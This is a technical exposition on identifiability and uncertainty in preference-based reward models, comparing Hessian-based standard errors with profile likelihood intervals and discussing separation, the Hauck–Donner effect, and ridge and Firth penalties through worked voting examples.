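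Suppose a developer writes the reward difference between a longer and a shorter answer as θ², so that extra length never lowers the reward. In 60 comparisons that differ only in length, people choose the longer answer 20 times. The best fit is θ = 0, where the first derivative of θ² is zero, so the Fisher information is also zero. An analyst using it alone would conclude that the choices provide no information about θ. But the second derivative of θ² is 2, and the values of p − y add up to 60 × 0.5 − 20 = 10, so the actual curvature is 2 × 10 = 20. The deviance confirms that the data constrain θ, since it exceeds 3.84 once θ is more than about 0.41 from zero.

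Wang and Hao found the same kind of error in biological models they fitted to measurements by least squares. In their six-parameter model of HIV infection, including the Hessian's second term raised the smallest eigenvalue almost a thousandfold for one patient. The resulting intervals were within 3% of the widths from a sampling method that does not rely on curvature, while intervals from the Fisher information were 25 to 31 times too wide. For another patient, both kinds of interval were within about 11% of the sampling results. In a model of protein build-up in the brain, including the second term raised the number of directions they counted as identifiable from 65 to 90, out of 136.

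The second sum can also make the curvature negative in some directions away from a minimum. *Follow the Winners* (2026) therefore drops it when updating a model trained on preferences, and keeps only the first sum, which never gives negative curvature. This is convenient for optimization, but the remaining matrix may no longer describe how the fit worsens away from its best point.

Statisticians disagree about whether observed or expected information gives better standard errors. Efron and Hinkley favoured observed information in 1978, whereas *Relative Performance of Expected and Observed Fisher Information in Covariance Estimation* (2013), a dissertation, concludes that expected information estimates the covariance of the best fit more accurately under reasonable conditions. Observed information is the natural choice for checking identifiability in a particular dataset because it measures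 the curvature of the log-likelihood for those data.

### Units and cut-offs

The Hessian's eigenvalues depend on the units of the features. The kidney analysis codes age as 0 for the 30-year-old and 1 for the 70-year-old. Coding it in years multiplies the age difference by 40 and divides the weight by 40. This changes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors but leaves every predicted vote the same. The condition number in the table is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, so it also depends on the units.

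| Unit of age | Eigenvalues | Condition number | Weakest direction (age, drinking, cancer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (0 or 1) | 207, 637, 716 | 3.5 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.38 |
| One year | 317, 643, 740,000 | 2,300 | 0.01, 0.84, 0.55 |
| One century | 49, 478, 646 | 13 | 0.97, 0.21, 0.12 |

The weakest direction hardly involves age when age is measured in years, but is almost entirely age when it is measured in centuries. The standard error of the age weight is 2.3% of the weight in all three cases. White and colleagues show that a suitable change of parameters can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers. Dividing each entry of the Hessian by the square roots of the two corresponding diagonal entries removes the effect of units, and the condition number is then about 3.5 for any unit of age. But this scaling does not remove the effect of redefining the features, for example by replacing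 two of them with their sum and difference.

There is no universal cut-off for a bad condition number. The question often comes up for "sloppy" models, whose eigenvalues spread over many powers of ten. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) puts the boundary for sloppiness at a smallest eigenvalue about a thousandth of the largest. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) finds no precise boundary in the literature, so it sets its own for non-sloppy models. It also warns that people sometimes wrongly assume the parameters of a sloppy model cannot be estimated. *The geometry of sloppiness* (2016) notes that the spread depends on the experimental design and on the parameter values at which it is computed.

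A condition number also does not reflect the amount of data. If only three people had taken the kidney survey and had voted in as close to the same proportions as possible, the condition number would still be about 3.5. But the standard error of the gap between drinking and cancer would rise from 0.057 to about 0.56, too large to establish that a gap of 0.79 is above zero. An analyst can avoid needing a cut-off by comparing a quantity's standard error with the size of difference the intended claim requires.

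### Curvature from a penalty

Many programs add a ridge penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, to keep the estimates from becoming too large. The penalty also adds a constant to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks AI agents by their results in games, uses such a penalty and notes that it makes every eigenvalue positive even when some agents have never played each other and share no opponents. Shen and colleagues describe the Bayesian equivalent, a normal prior on the weights that keeps the determinant of the matrix from being zero.

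The resulting standard errors can look informative even when they come entirely from the penalty. Suppose nobody has compared options A and B with each other or with anything else, and the penalty adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. Each score is then 0 with a standard error of 1, and the difference between them has a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.8. But the likelihood-based interval, which ignores the penalty, is infinite in both directions. An analyst can detect this by computing the Hessian without the penalty at the same parameter values, or by doubling the penalty and checking whether the standard errors shrink.

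A penalty can be harmless if it acts only on something that does not affect the choices. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) penalizes only the sum of all scores in a Bradley–Terry model, which fixes the arbitrary constant in the scores without biasing the differences between them. A ridge penalty also fixes the constant, but it shrinks those differences towards zero.

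### Curvature away from the best fit

The Hessian describes the likelihood at a single point. After the five-to-one vote, the curvature is 0.83 at the best-fit reward difference of 1.61, but 1.41 at a difference of −0.5 and only 0.11 at a difference of 4. The likelihood therefore falls faster below the best fit than above it, whereas an interval based on the curvature at the best fit is symmetric.

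| Votes for A and B | Curvature-based interval | Likelihood-based interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | −0.54 to 3.76 | −0.22 to 4.56 |
| 50 and 10 | 0.93 to 2.29 | 0.97 to 2.35 |

The mismatch is much smaller with sixty votes, because the likelihood then rules out values far from the best fit, where the curvature is very different. With a unanimous vote, the best fit goes to infinity and the curvature goes to zero.

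The log-likelihood of a nonlinear reward model can have several separate peaks, unlike that of a linear one. Preston and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model in which a second, slightly worse solution lies some distance from the best fit. Curvature at the best fit describes the 50% confidence region well but leaves out the part of the 95% region around the second solution. In their example, more data eventually rule that solution out.

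Positive curvature can also mislead when there is no second solution. Wang and Hao tested their Hessian-based criterion on a model of signalling inside cells, where it correctly separated the three parameters the data could bound from the four it could not. After they combined parameters to remove an exact redundancy, one product of two parameters was still poorly constrained. Its curvature was positive, so the criterion classified it as identifiable, though less stable than the other combinations. But when they fixed the product at larger and larger values and refitted the rest of the model each time, the loss of fit levelled off below the threshold, so the interval had no upper end.

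## The profile likelihood: refitting everything else

The profile likelihood comes from the same refitting that exposed the poorly constrained product in the cell-signalling model. We hold a parameter at each of a range of values and refit all the others. This traces the likelihood far from the best fit, where the Hessian gives only an extrapolation.

### The algorithm

For any quantity θ and any value c,

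profile deviance at c = 2 × [log-likelihood at the best fit − highest log-likelihood with θ = c]

The curve takes a loop of ordinary fits:

1. Fit the model with everything free and record the log-likelihood.
2. Move θ a small step away from its best-fit value and hold it there.
3. Refit all the other parameters, starting from their previous values.
4. Record the deviance and the refitted values.
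5. Keep moving outward until the deviance passes the threshold, or until the curve has levelled off or the step limit runs out.
6. Go back to the best fit and repeat in the other direction.

The software that Raue and colleagues published adapts the step size, taking long steps where the likelihood is flat and short ones where it is steep. By default, each step is sized to add a tenth of the threshold to the deviance, so a closed interval takes at least ten refits on each side, and the program stops after 100. Running out of steps does not prove that the curve never crosses the threshold, so it is often worth working out algebraically how the likelihood behaves at extreme parameter values.

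In a linear reward model, every refit is a logistic regression. Fixing w₁ at c makes its contribution to the reward difference, c·d₁, a known number, which most regression software accepts as an "offset". To profile a gap such as w₁ − w₂, the analyst writes w₁ as w₂ + g and holds g fixed.

The example of three patients and 300 votes needs only a calculator. Take the gap between b and c as the quantity of interest, which leaves one parameter to refit, the gap between a and c. The fit is best when a's expected wins equal its actual 135, so each refit solves

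100 × P(a over b) + 100 × P(a over c) = 135

With b and c held equal, both probabilities must be 67.5%, which puts a ahead of each by 0.73.

| b minus c (held) | a minus c (refitted) | a minus b (implied) | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 4.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| 0.35 (best fit) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 4.2 |

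The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.02 to 0.68, the two points where the deviance crosses 3.84. Without refitting, a's lead over c would stay at 0.91 when b and c are set equal. The deviance there would then be 5.8 instead of 4.4, and the interval would be too narrow.

### Where 3.84 comes from

With a lot of data, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola near its maximum. The profile deviance at the true value is then approximately

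[(estimate − true value) / standard error]²

If the model is correct and the choices are independent, the ratio in brackets follows a standard normal distribution, which lies within 1.96 of zero 95% of the time. Its square follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and is below 1.96², or 3.84, equally often. The interval of all values with a deviance below 3.84 therefore contains the true value in about 95% of surveys. The thresholds are 1.00 for 68%, 2.71 for 90% and 6.63 for 99%.

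The deviance has one degree of freedom, however many parameters the analyst refits, because only one quantity is held fixed. A joint region for all three kidney weights would need a threshold of 7.81 instead of 3.84. A value with a deviance of 3.84 makes the observed choices about 15% as probable as the best fit does.

### Three shapes

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, distinguish three typical profiles. A flat one indicates structural non-identifiability. One that worsens and then runs out into a plateau on at least one side indicates practical non-identifiability, provided the plateau lies below the threshold. One that keeps worsening on both sides belongs to an identifiable parameter. The three patients can produce all of these shapes:

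| Quantity | Best fit | Profile deviance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a, with no reference option | not unique | zero everywhere | −∞ to ∞ |
| b minus c | 0.35 | rises without limit on both sides | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| (a minus c) divided by (b minus c) | 2.6 | levels off at 4.4 | 1.4 to about 35 |

The ratio in the last row is a's lead over c divided by b's lead over c. Its deviance is 1.2 at a ratio of 5, 2.6 at 10 and 4.2 at 100, and it never exceeds 4.4, however large the ratio. This plateau is just above the 95% threshold, so the 95% interval has an upper end. The 99% threshold is 6.63, so the 99% interval has no upper end, and the ratio is practically non-identifiable at that level even though it is identifiable at 95%.

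In the refits, b's lead over c shrinks towards zero as the ratio grows, while a's lead settles at 0.73. The profile therefore levels off at the deviance of the hypothesis that b and c are equal. The votes barely exclude that hypothesis, and a ratio can be arbitrarily large when its denominator might be zero. On the flat profile in the first row, raising a's score by 1 makes the refit raise the other two by 1 as well, which shows that the flatness comes from the shared constant. When a profile fails to close, it is worth plotting the refitted parameters against the held one to see which of them move to compensate.

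Plateaus also cause trouble for Bayesian sampling, which draws parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data and a prior. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues compared sampling with profiling on a model of how cells take up the hormone erythropoietin. For one practically non-identifiable rate, the best fit was near 10^−1.8, but most samples were above 1, on the plateau. They fell there because the plateau is long, not because they fit better. The range the prior allows, here 10^−5 to 10^5, determines how much of the plateau can be sampled. After the researchers added data, the samples gathered near the original best fit.

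### The JAK-STAT demonstration

Raue and colleagues published the method's best-known demonstration in 2009, applying it to the JAK-STAT pathway, which carries erythropoietin's signal from the cell surface to the nucleus. In their model, an active receptor activates the protein STAT at rate p₁. Activated STAT molecules pair up at rate p₂, and the pairs enter the nucleus at rate p₃, then separate and return at a rate set by p₄. The experiment measured activated STAT and total STAT outside the nucleus, both in arbitrary units, so the model also needs two scale factors, s₁ and s₂. The unknown starting amount of STAT is the seventh parameter.

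Four profiles were flat: those of p₂, s₁, s₂ and the starting amount. Along each of them, the refitted values kept three products constant:

p₂ × starting amount, s₁ × starting amount, s₂ × starting amount

Doubling every quantity of STAT while halving p₂ and both scale factors leaves the measurements unchanged, because the experiment did not fix an absolute concentration. The refits can recover such relations unambiguously only if the parameters have a single degree of freedom between them. With two or more, holding one parameter fixed does not determine the others.

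The deviance for the import rate p₃ rose at low values but levelled off at high values, so the data gave a lower limit but no upper limit. The table gives the intervals as base-10 logarithms.

| Parameter | Best fit | Likelihood-based interval | Curvature-based interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁, activation | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| p₂, pairing | −1.00 | −∞ to ∞ | −33 to 31 |
| p₃, entry into the nucleus | −0.49 | −1.14 to ∞ | −1.14 to 0.15 |
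| p₄, return | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.78 | 0.28 to 0.56 |

The curvature-based interval for p₂ spans 64 powers of ten, so it wouldn't mislead anyone. The interval for p₃ is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary, somewhat imprecise estimate.

These intervals use a threshold of about 8.2, which is meant to cover all seven parameters jointly with 68% confidence. When Wang and Hao reanalysed the model, the profile of p₃ crossed their 68% and 95% thresholds on both sides, so they counted p₃ as identifiable. If they used the usual one-parameter thresholds, 1.00 and 3.84, the plateau probably lies between 3.84 and 8.2 and the two results are compatible. Anyone who reports a parameter as practically non-identifiable should state the threshold used.

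Raue and colleagues also used the profiles to choose new measurements. Along the profile of p₃, the predicted amounts of single and paired STAT changed in opposite directions, so knowing the paired fraction would help determine p₃. They then added two hypothetical measurements to the data: a starting concentration of 200 ± 20 nanomolar and a paired fraction of 0.90 ± 0.05 after 20 minutes. With these added, all the flat profiles had a minimum and the interval for p₃ became finite, but the pairing rate p₂ was still practically non-identifiable.

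Each profile took 54 ± 18 seconds on a 1 GHz processor. In a separate test with up to 20 free parameters, the total time for all profiles grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.6 or 1.8, depending on what the simulated experiment measured. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplied the time by about 3 to 3.5. The profiles can run in parallel, and an analyst needs only those for the quantities to be interpreted. Profiling a linear reward model takes very little computation, but profiling a neural network requires a training run for every refit.

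### Can curvature do the same job?

Raue and colleagues argue that curvature cannot detect practical non-identifiability. If a parameter is structurally identifiable, its standard error from the Hessian may be large but is finite, and so is the interval. The Hessian approximates the deviance by a parabola, which rises without limit, so it cannot represent a deviance that levels off below the threshold. Wieland and colleagues add examples from synthetic biology in which the interval from the Fisher information is too wide, too narrow, or finite when the profile interval is unbounded. In one case the curvature was so slight that practical non-identifiability looked structural.

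Defenders of local measures reply that profiles are expensive and that curvature answers a different question. Wang and Hao (2025), in *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models*, call profiling infeasible for large models and cite one with 48 parameters. They define practical identifiability so that all parameters have it exactly when the Fisher information matrix is invertible. One of their test cases is the curve

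θ₁ + θ₂t² + θ₃[(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) + 2]

The term in square brackets equals 2 when t is 1, 2 or 3, so measurements at those times determine θ₁ + 2θ₃ but not θ₁ or θ₃ separately. Only θ₂ was identifiable according to both their local index and the profiles.

In their later work, they keep the full Hessian and measure how far an estimate would move if the data changed slightly, whereas a profile keeps the data fixed and shows which parameter values remain compatible with them. They say that the agreement between their results and the profiles of the seven JAK-STAT parameters does not establish that the two methods are equivalent for nonlinear models in general.

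A vote of five to one shows that the two questions differ. The estimated reward difference is 1.61, and its local sensitivity is 1.2 per vote switched. At that rate, switching the one dissenting vote would raise the estimate to about 2.8, but the switch makes the vote unanimous and the estimate goes to infinity. Local sensitivity is accurate for changes much smaller than one vote, whereas someone interpreting a survey of six people is concerned with whole votes. In practice, the definition based on an invertible matrix also needs a numerical cut-off for "zero", and Wang and Hao's varies between models from 10^−4 to 10^−6.

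There is a cheaper form of refitting for analysts who only want to find flat directions. Kreutz (2017), in *An easy and efficient approach for testing identifiability of parameters*, refits the model once with a penalty that pulls the parameters to a distance R from the best fit, minimizing

deviance + (distance from the best fit − R)² / R²

If some direction is flat, the parameters can move the full distance without worsening the fit, and the minimum is zero. Otherwise the minimum is positive and at most 1. In the kidney survey, where the smallest eigenvalue is 207, setting R = 1 gives a minimum of 207/208, or 0.995. Kreutz runs the fit from five starting points as a precaution. The test can replace the search for flat directions but not the profile itself, because it does not show whether a 95% interval is finite.

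*Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) chooses profiles as a good balance between information and computation. In *Invariant Image Reparameterisation*, Maclaren, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers rarely combine profiles with eigenvalue analysis, although each has its own limitations. For a linear reward model, there is little reason not to use both.

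### How the two checks are related

Close to the best fit, the two checks coincide. If θ moves by a small amount t, the refit moves the other parameters by −G⁻¹h·t. What remains is the Schur complement from the kidney example, here in square brackets:

profile deviance ≈ [H(θ, θ) − hᵀG⁻¹h] t²

An analyst therefore gets a curvature-based interval by replacing the profile with the parabola that matches it at its lowest point. With enough data, the replacement makes little difference. For the age weight in the kidney survey, the profile and curvature-based intervals both run from −2.53 to −2.31.

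With little data, the parabola, unlike the profile, depends on the scale chosen for the quantity. For example, the five-to-one vote can be used to estimate the reward difference, the share of people who prefer A, or the odds.

| Scale | Best fit | Curvature-based interval | Likelihood-based interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward difference | 1.61 | −0.54 to 3.76 | −0.22 to 4.56 |
| Share preferring A | 83% | 54% to 113% | 45% to 99% |
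| Odds of preferring A | 5 | −5.7 to 15.7 | 0.81 to 96 |

The last column gives the same interval in three units. Converting a value to another unit does not change the probability it assigns to the votes, so its deviance stays the same. The curvature-based intervals contradict each other. The interval for shares excludes 50%, which seems to show that most people prefer A, but the interval for reward differences includes zero, the value for an even split. Two of the curvature-based intervals also contain impossible values.

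### Why a linear reward model has no plateaus

Raue and colleagues' objection to curvature is much weaker for the weights of a linear reward model. If the best fit is finite and unique, every weight has a finite likelihood-based interval at every confidence level.

The proof uses only the shape of the log-likelihood. Let f(w) be the negative log-likelihood and ŵ the best fit. The second derivative of f in any direction v is Σ p(1 − p)(d · v)², which is never negative, so f is convex (equivalently, the log-likelihood is concave). Because the best fit is unique, f is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius 1 around ŵ, by at least some amount δ > 0. Now take any w at a distance t ≥ 1 from ŵ. The straight line from ŵ to w crosses the sphere at the point (1 − 1/t)ŵ + (1/t)w, and convexity gives

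f(ŵ) + δ ≤ (1 − 1/t) f(ŵ) + (1/t) f(w)

Rearranging,

f(w) ≥ f(ŵ) + tδ

The deviance at distance t is at least 2tδ, so it eventually exceeds any threshold. All weight vectors with a deviance below 3.84 lie within a distance of 3.84/(2δ), or within 1 if that is larger. Each weight, and each weighted sum of the weights, therefore has a finite interval.

For the five-to-one vote, δ is 0.33, which guarantees that the interval ends within 5.8 of the best fit. Its upper end is actually 2.9 above the best fit. The upper end is finite because of the single vote for B, which adds about 2 to the deviance for each additional unit of reward difference when the difference is large.

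An unbounded interval in a preference model with no flat direction must then have one of three causes. The data may be separated, as with five unanimous votes, so that no finite best fit exists. The quantity may be a nonlinear function of the weights, such as the ratio of two leads. The reward may also be nonlinear in its parameters, as in a neural network. An analyst who finds that the profile for a single weight of a linear model levels off should check first for separation and then for a bug.

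The result means that when the best fit is finite and unique, the Hessian and the profile agree on whether a weight has bounds and can disagree only on where those bounds are. It does not determine how wide the interval is.

### Profiles of predictions

The held quantity need not be a parameter. Wieland and colleagues define a prediction profile as the best fit attainable when the model must make a given prediction:

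prediction profile deviance at z = 2 × [log-likelihood at the best fit − highest log-likelihood among settings that predict z]

In a preference model, z could be the share of people who would choose A over B, even if nobody has compared them. A linear reward model needs no new method for this, because the log-odds of any choice are a linear combination of the weights. For example, the kidney model predicts that 70% of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 73%. Predictions can be well determined even when individual parameters are not, if changes in the parameters cancel out in the prediction.

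### From a narrow interval to an interpretable weight

A narrow interval by itself does not entitle anyone to say what people value. The inference needs four premises:

1. The best fit exists, and the software found it.
2. The quantity has the same value under every reward function that gives the same choice probabilities.
3. The threshold is calibrated, so that intervals built this way contain the true value about as often as advertised.
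4. The model of how people choose is right.

If all four hold, the interval contains the values that the data support for a real feature of people's preferences, and a claim that is true for every value in the interval is safe to make at the stated confidence level.

The first premise mostly holds in a linear reward model because convexity prevents an optimizer from getting stuck at a lower peak, though separation is still possible. In nonlinear models the profile provides a partial check, because a negative deviance means a refit has found a higher likelihood than the supposed best fit. Sudden jumps in the profile are another warning. The JAK-STAT profiles of p₃ and p₄ jumped where the fit switched to a different local optimum.

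Profiles are a poor test of the second premise once the analyst has adopted a convention. If c's score is set to zero, the profile for b's score closes, but the interval it gives is for the difference between the two scores. Penalties can hide the problem more thoroughly. When Wang and Hao added a regularization term to their polynomial example, the profiles of all three parameters closed, although the measurements still could not separate θ₁ from θ₃. The algebraic check for equivalent rewards therefore has to come before the profile, and the profile should use the likelihood without any penalty.

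Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) warn in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* that a narrow interval may not contain the true value as often as expected, and recommend checking coverage as well as width. An analyst can check coverage by simulating many surveys from the fitted model and counting how often the resulting intervals contain the value used in the simulation. The simulation has to reproduce features such as the 28 choices made by each kidney respondent, or it will repeat the original calculation's mistake.

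Neither check tests the fourth premise, because both measure the loss of fit relative to the best version of the same model. In the kidney survey, the 95% interval for the single cancer weight runs from −1.32 to −1.14. None of the four cancer penalties implied by the separate patient scores lies in that range, although those estimates are less precise. The survey determines the average penalty precisely, but people may not apply that penalty to any of the patients.

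## One-sided comparisons and estimates that run to infinity

Both checks measure how much the fit worsens away from the best fit, but some data sets, such as the five unanimous votes for A, have no finite best fit. This happens whenever some change in the parameters makes at least one observed choice more probable and none less probable, a pattern called separation. Fitting software usually stops at a finite value anyway and prints an estimate and standard error that depend on where it stopped.

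### Ford's condition

If every option has its own score, the scores are finite, and unique up to the usual constant, if and only if each group has beaten the other at least once for every way of splitting the options into two groups. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957. The three patients meet it easily, since each of them beat each of the others at least 28 times. Wu and colleagues point out that when the condition fails, either nobody compared some group with the rest or nobody ever preferred a member of that group to an option outside it. In the first case the gap between the groups could take any value, and in the second it is infinite.

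Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn this into a graph search. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, and look for chains of arrows between each pair of options:

- If chains run in both directions, the fitted reward difference is finite.
- If a chain runs in one direction only, the fitted probability of that preference is 1, even if nobody compared the two options directly.
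- If there is no chain, every probability fits equally well.

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example with four options, relabeled here. A beat B by two votes to one, C beat D by two votes to one, and A beat C in the only comparison between the two pairs. That single comparison makes four of the six estimated reward differences infinite, including the one between B and D, which nobody compared. The differences within each pair are finite, at log 2 (about 0.69), but weakly determined because each is based on only three votes.

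### The condition for stated features

In a linear reward model, the corresponding result comes from Albert and Anderson's 1984 work on logistic regression. For each comparison, let d be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The data are separated if some change v in the weights satisfies

d · v ≥ 0 for every comparison, and d · v > 0 for at least one

Adding t times v to the weights raises the reward difference in favour of each chosen option by t(d · v). No choice becomes less probable and at least one becomes more probable, so the fit keeps improving as t grows. If no such v exists and no direction is exactly flat, moving far enough in any direction drives the probability of some observed choice towards zero, so the likelihood peaks at a finite point.

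Separation is complete if every d · v is positive, in which case the fitted model can give every observed choice a probability arbitrarily close to 1. It is quasi-complete if some d · v are zero, as in Yan's example, and some differences then stay finite.

Ford's condition is the special case in which each option's only feature is its identity. If a group has beaten outsiders but never lost to one, raising all its members' scores by the same amount is a separating change. Conversely, if v is a separating change to the scores, at least one comparison has a winner that gains more than its loser. The options that gain at least as much as that winner form a group that has never lost to an outsider, because d · v would be negative for any such loss.

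Checking features one at a time can miss separation. Suppose an annotator first chooses an answer that is 2 points more accurate but 1 point less concise than the other answer, and then one that is 2 points more concise but 1 point less accurate. Neither feature alone predicts both choices, but their sum does, so raising both weights together separates the data.

A linear program searches all combinations at once:

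maximize Σ d · v, subject to d · v ≥ 0 for every comparison and −1 ≤ vⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight

If the data are separated, the maximum is positive and the solution v identifies weights whose estimates run to infinity. Otherwise, the maximum is zero. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, prove that a single criterion of this kind covers a wide family of models, including probit models and rankings of several options, so replacing the logistic curve with a normal one does not solve the problem. A full ranking counts as a chain of comparisons between neighbours, so one annotator's ranking of four answers is completely separated if each answer has its own score.

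The program becomes hard to solve when there are many features, according to *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019). In *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets*, Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis (2023) ran such a program on data from about 5.5 million flights with 37 explanatory variables, and it had not finished after 12 hours on a laptop. Some of the estimates for those data were infinite, so a large sample does not rule out separation, especially when there are many features.

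*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) describes a shortcut for data that are probably not separated. If a subset of the choices varies in every feature direction and is not separated, the full data set cannot be separated either, because adding choices can only rule out candidates for v.

### Ten choices out of ten

Suppose people prefer A to B in 10 of 10 choices. If the reward difference is z, the log-likelihood is −10 log(1 + exp(−z)), which approaches zero as z grows but never reaches it. Measured from that limit, the deviance is

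20 log(1 + exp(−z))

This is below 3.84 whenever z is above 1.55, so the likelihood-based interval runs from 1.55 to infinity, or from about 83% to 100% support for A. The usual threshold is only approximate here, and an exact binomial calculation gives a lower end of 0.81, or 69% support. Both intervals exclude an even split, under which ten unanimous votes for A would have a probability of 1 in 1,024.

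The Hessian gives a very different answer, which depends on where the optimizer stops.

| Optimizer stops at | Deviance there | Standard error | Curvature-based interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3.9 | −2.6 to 12.6 |
| 8 | 0.007 | 17 | −26 to 42 |
| 15 | 0.000006 | 572 | −1,106 to 1,136 |

If the optimizer stops at 8, the interval from −26 to 42 wrongly includes values at which B is better, even far better. The profile hardly depends on the stopping point, because the log-likelihood at 8 is already within 0.004 of its limit.

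Rusch and colleagues give an example from a survey about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual user fee had also visited it, so the estimated coefficient for paying the fee should be infinite. The statistics program R instead reported 15.98, with a standard error of 602.9 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst could easily conclude that the fee was irrelevant and drop it, although paying it perfectly predicted a visit.

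Such symptoms are also unreliable as a test. When Rusch and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds, the program stopped at a plausible-looking estimate of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, and only the warnings during fitting revealed the problem.

Software can also compute a profile interval incorrectly. For the log-odds model, R's profiling routine put the lower end of the interval at −25.6 and returned no upper end. The lower end is strange, probably because the routine scales its steps by the Hessian's standard error, so its first step would have been in the hundreds. Profiling over a fixed grid of values avoids this problem.

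### Why curvature vanishes as evidence accumulates

The ten-vote example is an extreme case of the Hauck–Donner effect, which Hauck and Donner described in 1977. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, says the effect occurs when the Wald statistic stops rising as the estimate moves away from the hypothesized value. The Wald statistic is the squared ratio of an estimate to its standard error. The table gives the unsquared ratio for the hypothesis that A and B have equal rewards.

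| Votes for A and B | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio | Deviance of equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 and 2 | 1.39 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 and 0 (stopped at 8) | 8 | 17 | 0.5 | 13.9 |

The unanimous vote is the strongest evidence for A according to the deviance and the weakest according to the ratio. At a large difference z, the curvature is about 10 exp(−z), so the standard error grows in proportion to exp(z/2), which soon outpaces z. The curvature measures how well the votes distinguish nearby differences, and they barely distinguish 8 from 9 because both predict near-certain choices. The deviance compares the fit at zero with the best attainable fit. Each further vote for A adds 1.39 to the deviance and raises the lower end of the interval, from 1.55 after ten votes to 2.29 after twenty and 3.94 after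 a hundred.

The effect can also distort finite estimates. For votes on a single pair, the ratio of the estimated reward difference to its standard error peaks at a difference of 2.4, or about 92% agreement, regardless of how many people vote. With 100 votes, the ratio is 6.6 for a 92 to 8 split but only 4.6 for a 99 to 1 split.

In Hauck and Donner's example, which Yee reanalyses, two groups each had 100 people, and 25 people in the first group had the outcome of interest. As the number with the outcome in the second group increased, the Wald statistic rose until that number reached about 91 and then fell, while the likelihood-ratio statistic kept rising. Yee also proves that the Wald statistic cannot fall this way in such a two-by-two table unless the log-odds ratio is at least 2. An analyst should therefore be wary of dismissing a large reward weight because its standard error is also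 large, even when the data are not separated.

### Penalties that make the estimate finite

A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2)z² from the log-likelihood. The estimate then satisfies

10 / (1 + exp(z)) = λz

where the left side is the upward pull of the votes and the right side is the downward pull of the penalty. A smaller λ lets the estimate climb further before the two balance. The table compares several values of λ with Firth's correction, another penalty. Its intervals use the curvature of the log-likelihood and the penalty together.

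| Penalty | Reward difference | Predicted share for A | Curvature-based interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 83.7% | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 3.4 | 96.6% | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 5.2 | 99.5% | −2.6 to 13.1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | 7.2 | 99.93% | −14 to 29 |
| Firth's correction | 3.0 | 95.5% | 0.2 to 5.9 |

The votes are the same in every row, so the penalty sets the size of the estimate. Each tenfold cut in λ adds between 1.7 and 2.0 to the estimate. Weakening the penalty to give the data more influence also brings back the implausible intervals.

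David Firth proposed his correction in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates. In logistic regression it adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. For a single pair, this is the same as adding half a vote to each side, which makes the result 10.5 to 0.5 and the estimate log 21, or 3.04. Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis cite a proof that the corrected estimates are always finite in logistic regression, provided no feature is redundant.

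Firth's correction is a good default for a small survey with stated features because it has no constant to tune and its predictions don't change with a feature's units. But its estimate for a unanimous pair depends on how many people voted. After 100 unanimous votes the estimate is 5.3, so a chart of corrected scores can show one option far ahead of another merely because more people compared it. Applying the 3.84 threshold to the penalized likelihood gives an interval from 1.0 to 7.9 after ten unanimous votes, and the upper limit comes entirely from the correction.

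Ridge penalties suit prediction, where an analyst can choose λ by testing the model on choices left out of the fit. But the result depends on the units of the features. The equivalent normal prior has variance 1/λ, so λ = 0.1 amounts to a prior belief that the difference is probably within about 3 of zero. A prior is most defensible when it comes from outside knowledge, such as how lopsided votes on similar options have been. Rusch and colleagues list several priors used for separated data, including the Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails give more probability to very large differences than a normal prior does. A Cauchy prior with a scale of 2.5 gives an estimate of about 3.2 for the ten votes.

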